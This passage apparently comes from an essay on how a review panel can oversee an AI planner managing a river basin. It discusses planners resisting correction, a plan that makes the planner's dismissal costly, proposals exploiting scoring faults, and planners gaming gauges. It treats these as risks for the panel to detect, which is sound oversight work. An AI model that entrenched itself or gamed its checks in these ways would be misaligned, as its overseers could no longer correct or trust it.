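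Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, which partly supports Turner and colleagues. But he finds no bias towards survival or gathering resources. A new and disruptive agent might even leave less to chance by ending its own existence.

Whether such an agent would resist correction depends partly on whether it would protect its present goals. Gallow finds a bias toward protecting them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that an agent doesn't have to preserve its goals to be rational in pursuing them. This dispute is about ideal agents, whereas developers train real planners for particular tasks. These results give the panel a reason to check whether a plan resists correction, but the panel can't use them to estimate how likely such resistance is.

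The panel can check by asking who may use each option the plan keeps open. Suppose two versions of the river plan hold the same reserve of money and the same spare storage. In the first, the authority's board controls the reserve, contracts end at three months' notice, and local engineers can run the reservoir gates from a written manual. In the second, the planner allocates the reserve, contracts last ten years, and only the planner's software can operate the gates. Both may do equally well in wet, average and dry decades, so a test of robustness to weather would not distinguish them.

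The test would distinguish the two versions if the panel added a future in which it dismisses the planner in year three. If dismissal costs $10 million under the first version and $120 million under the second, the second is robust mainly against the panel's own decisions. A good plan may still make some decisions expensive to reverse, since cancelling a half-built dam is always expensive. The panel should then ask what it gets in return for each option it loses.

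### Choosing the best of a hundred proposals

When a system generates many proposals, as in Drexler's open agency model, the panel has to score them, so it will tend to overrate the winner, even though having many proposals seems to give it more control. A planner makes the same error when it picks from many plans by its own forecasts.

Suppose the planner submits 100 plans whose real benefits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the panel scores each plan with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1 unit. The highest score will be about 3.55 units above average, but the winning plan's real benefit will be only about 1.77 units above average. The rest of its lead is error, because errors account for half the variance in the scores.

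In general, the share of the lead that is real is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the real benefits and e is the standard deviation of the errors.

| Size of scoring errors, compared with real differences | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| Equally large | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| Twice as large | 5.61 | 1.12 |

The panel is still right to prefer the winning plan, which on average beats a plan chosen at random, but it makes a mistake if it takes the plan's score at face value. Suppose the winning plan requires new works that cost 2.5 units more than those in an average plan. The works look worthwhile if the plan's lead is 3.55 units, as it appears to be, but they lose money because the real lead is 1.77. The authority faces the same problem whenever a feedback plan lets the planner test 100 revised rules on last year's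 data and adopt the one that did best.

Scoring errors do more harm if a plan can exploit them. Suppose each proposal has a 1 in 100 chance of having average real benefits but gaining 10 extra points from a fault in the scoring, by accident or design. Among 100 proposals, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will gain these points, and it will almost certainly win. Among 1,000 proposals, the chance is over 99.9 per cent, so asking for more proposals makes the chosen plan worse.

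The best response is to score the leading proposals again with new evidence. If the second score has an independent error, the winner's average lead falls to its real value of 1.77, and the panel can see how much it had overrated the plan. If the panel averages four independent scores for every proposal, the typical error halves, and 80 per cent of the winner's lead is real. The panel could keep some simulated decades secret from the planner to use for these extra scores.

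### Telling bad luck from bad planning

The panel could also wait and judge the planner by its record. Suppose the planner promises that 60 per cent of its plans will succeed, when the true figure is 50 per cent. The panel wants no more than a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accusing a planner that keeps its promise, and an 80 per cent chance of catching one that succeeds only half the time. The number of completed plans it needs is approximately

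n = [(1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.842 × √(0.5 × 0.5)) / 0.1]² ≈ 150

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-curve values for the 5 and 80 per cent that the panel chose, and 0.1 is the gap between the two success rates. With 150 results, the panel would conclude that the planner was falling short if about 80 or fewer plans had succeeded. If the true rate were 55 per cent, the panel would need about 600 results.

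An authority that completes 15 plans a year would need ten years to collect 150 results. After 20 plans, a planner with a true success rate of 50 per cent has a 25 per cent chance of matching or beating the promised 60 per cent. A planner with a true rate of 60 per cent has a 24 per cent chance of succeeding in half its plans or fewer, so the panel can easily dismiss the better planner and keep the worse one.

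The risk of a rare disaster is even harder to judge from feedback. If a levee has a 3 per cent chance of failing each year instead of the promised 1 per cent, it still has a 74 per cent chance of surviving the decade. If it does survive, feedback gives the panel no warning, and the run of safe years may persuade the panel to relax its checks.

Collecting more results at once helps less when the results are correlated. The authority could apply the same rule in 40 irrigation districts, but a drought would affect them all. If the correlation between any two districts' results is 0.1, the 40 results give about as much information about the average success rate as 8 independent ones.

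A better reply is to compare the planner's rule with an alternative under the same conditions. Suppose the planner's rule gains 5 units of water a year over the old rule, while the weather makes the yearly total vary by about 20 units. If the panel knows only the old rule's long-run average, it needs about 99 years to detect the gain with the same 5 and 80 per cent standards. But it could use a model of the basin to estimate what the old rule would have delivered in each year's actual weather. If the yearly difference between the two rules varies by only 5 units, about 7 years are enough. The result is only as reliable as the model, so someone other than the planner should build the model.

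The panel can also ask for predictions it can check early, such as how far the water table will fall by next spring. These would expose a planner that misunderstands the basin, but they would be less useful against one that predicts next spring accurately and has made a poor plan for year eight.

### When feedback helps the reviewer

Feedback helps the panel when someone can still undo a step after learning it was a mistake. The authority can change a release rule next week, but it cannot easily restore a wetland it has drained. It should try reversible steps first and put off the others until it has results. A step can be reversible in law but not in practice. If the authority promises cheap water for a trial period and farmers plant orchards, it will struggle to raise the price later.

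The panel also needs measurements that the planner does not control. A separate agency could run the gauges and check a random tenth of the readings by hand. If anyone, including the planner, altered 20 readings, there is about a 12 per cent chance that the checks would miss them all. This protects the panel against false readings, but not against a planner that improves the flow only where there are gauges. The agency should therefore move some gauges without telling the planner.

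Finally, the panel has to be able to stop the plan in time. If a deviation doubles every T days, people can first detect it at size e, and it does lasting harm at size E, the time available is

T × log₂(E / e)

The horizon formula also applies here, with the panel's reaction time in place of its foresight. Suppose salt is seeping into an aquifer, its concentration doubles every 60 days, and the tests can detect one sixteenth of the harmful level. The panel then has 240 days between detection and harm. If the authority needs 30 days to confirm the result, 60 to reach a decision and 90 to shut the wells, it can stop the damage with 60 days to spare. If the concentration doubled every two days, the panel would have only 8 days and would have to approve an automatic shutdown before pumping began.
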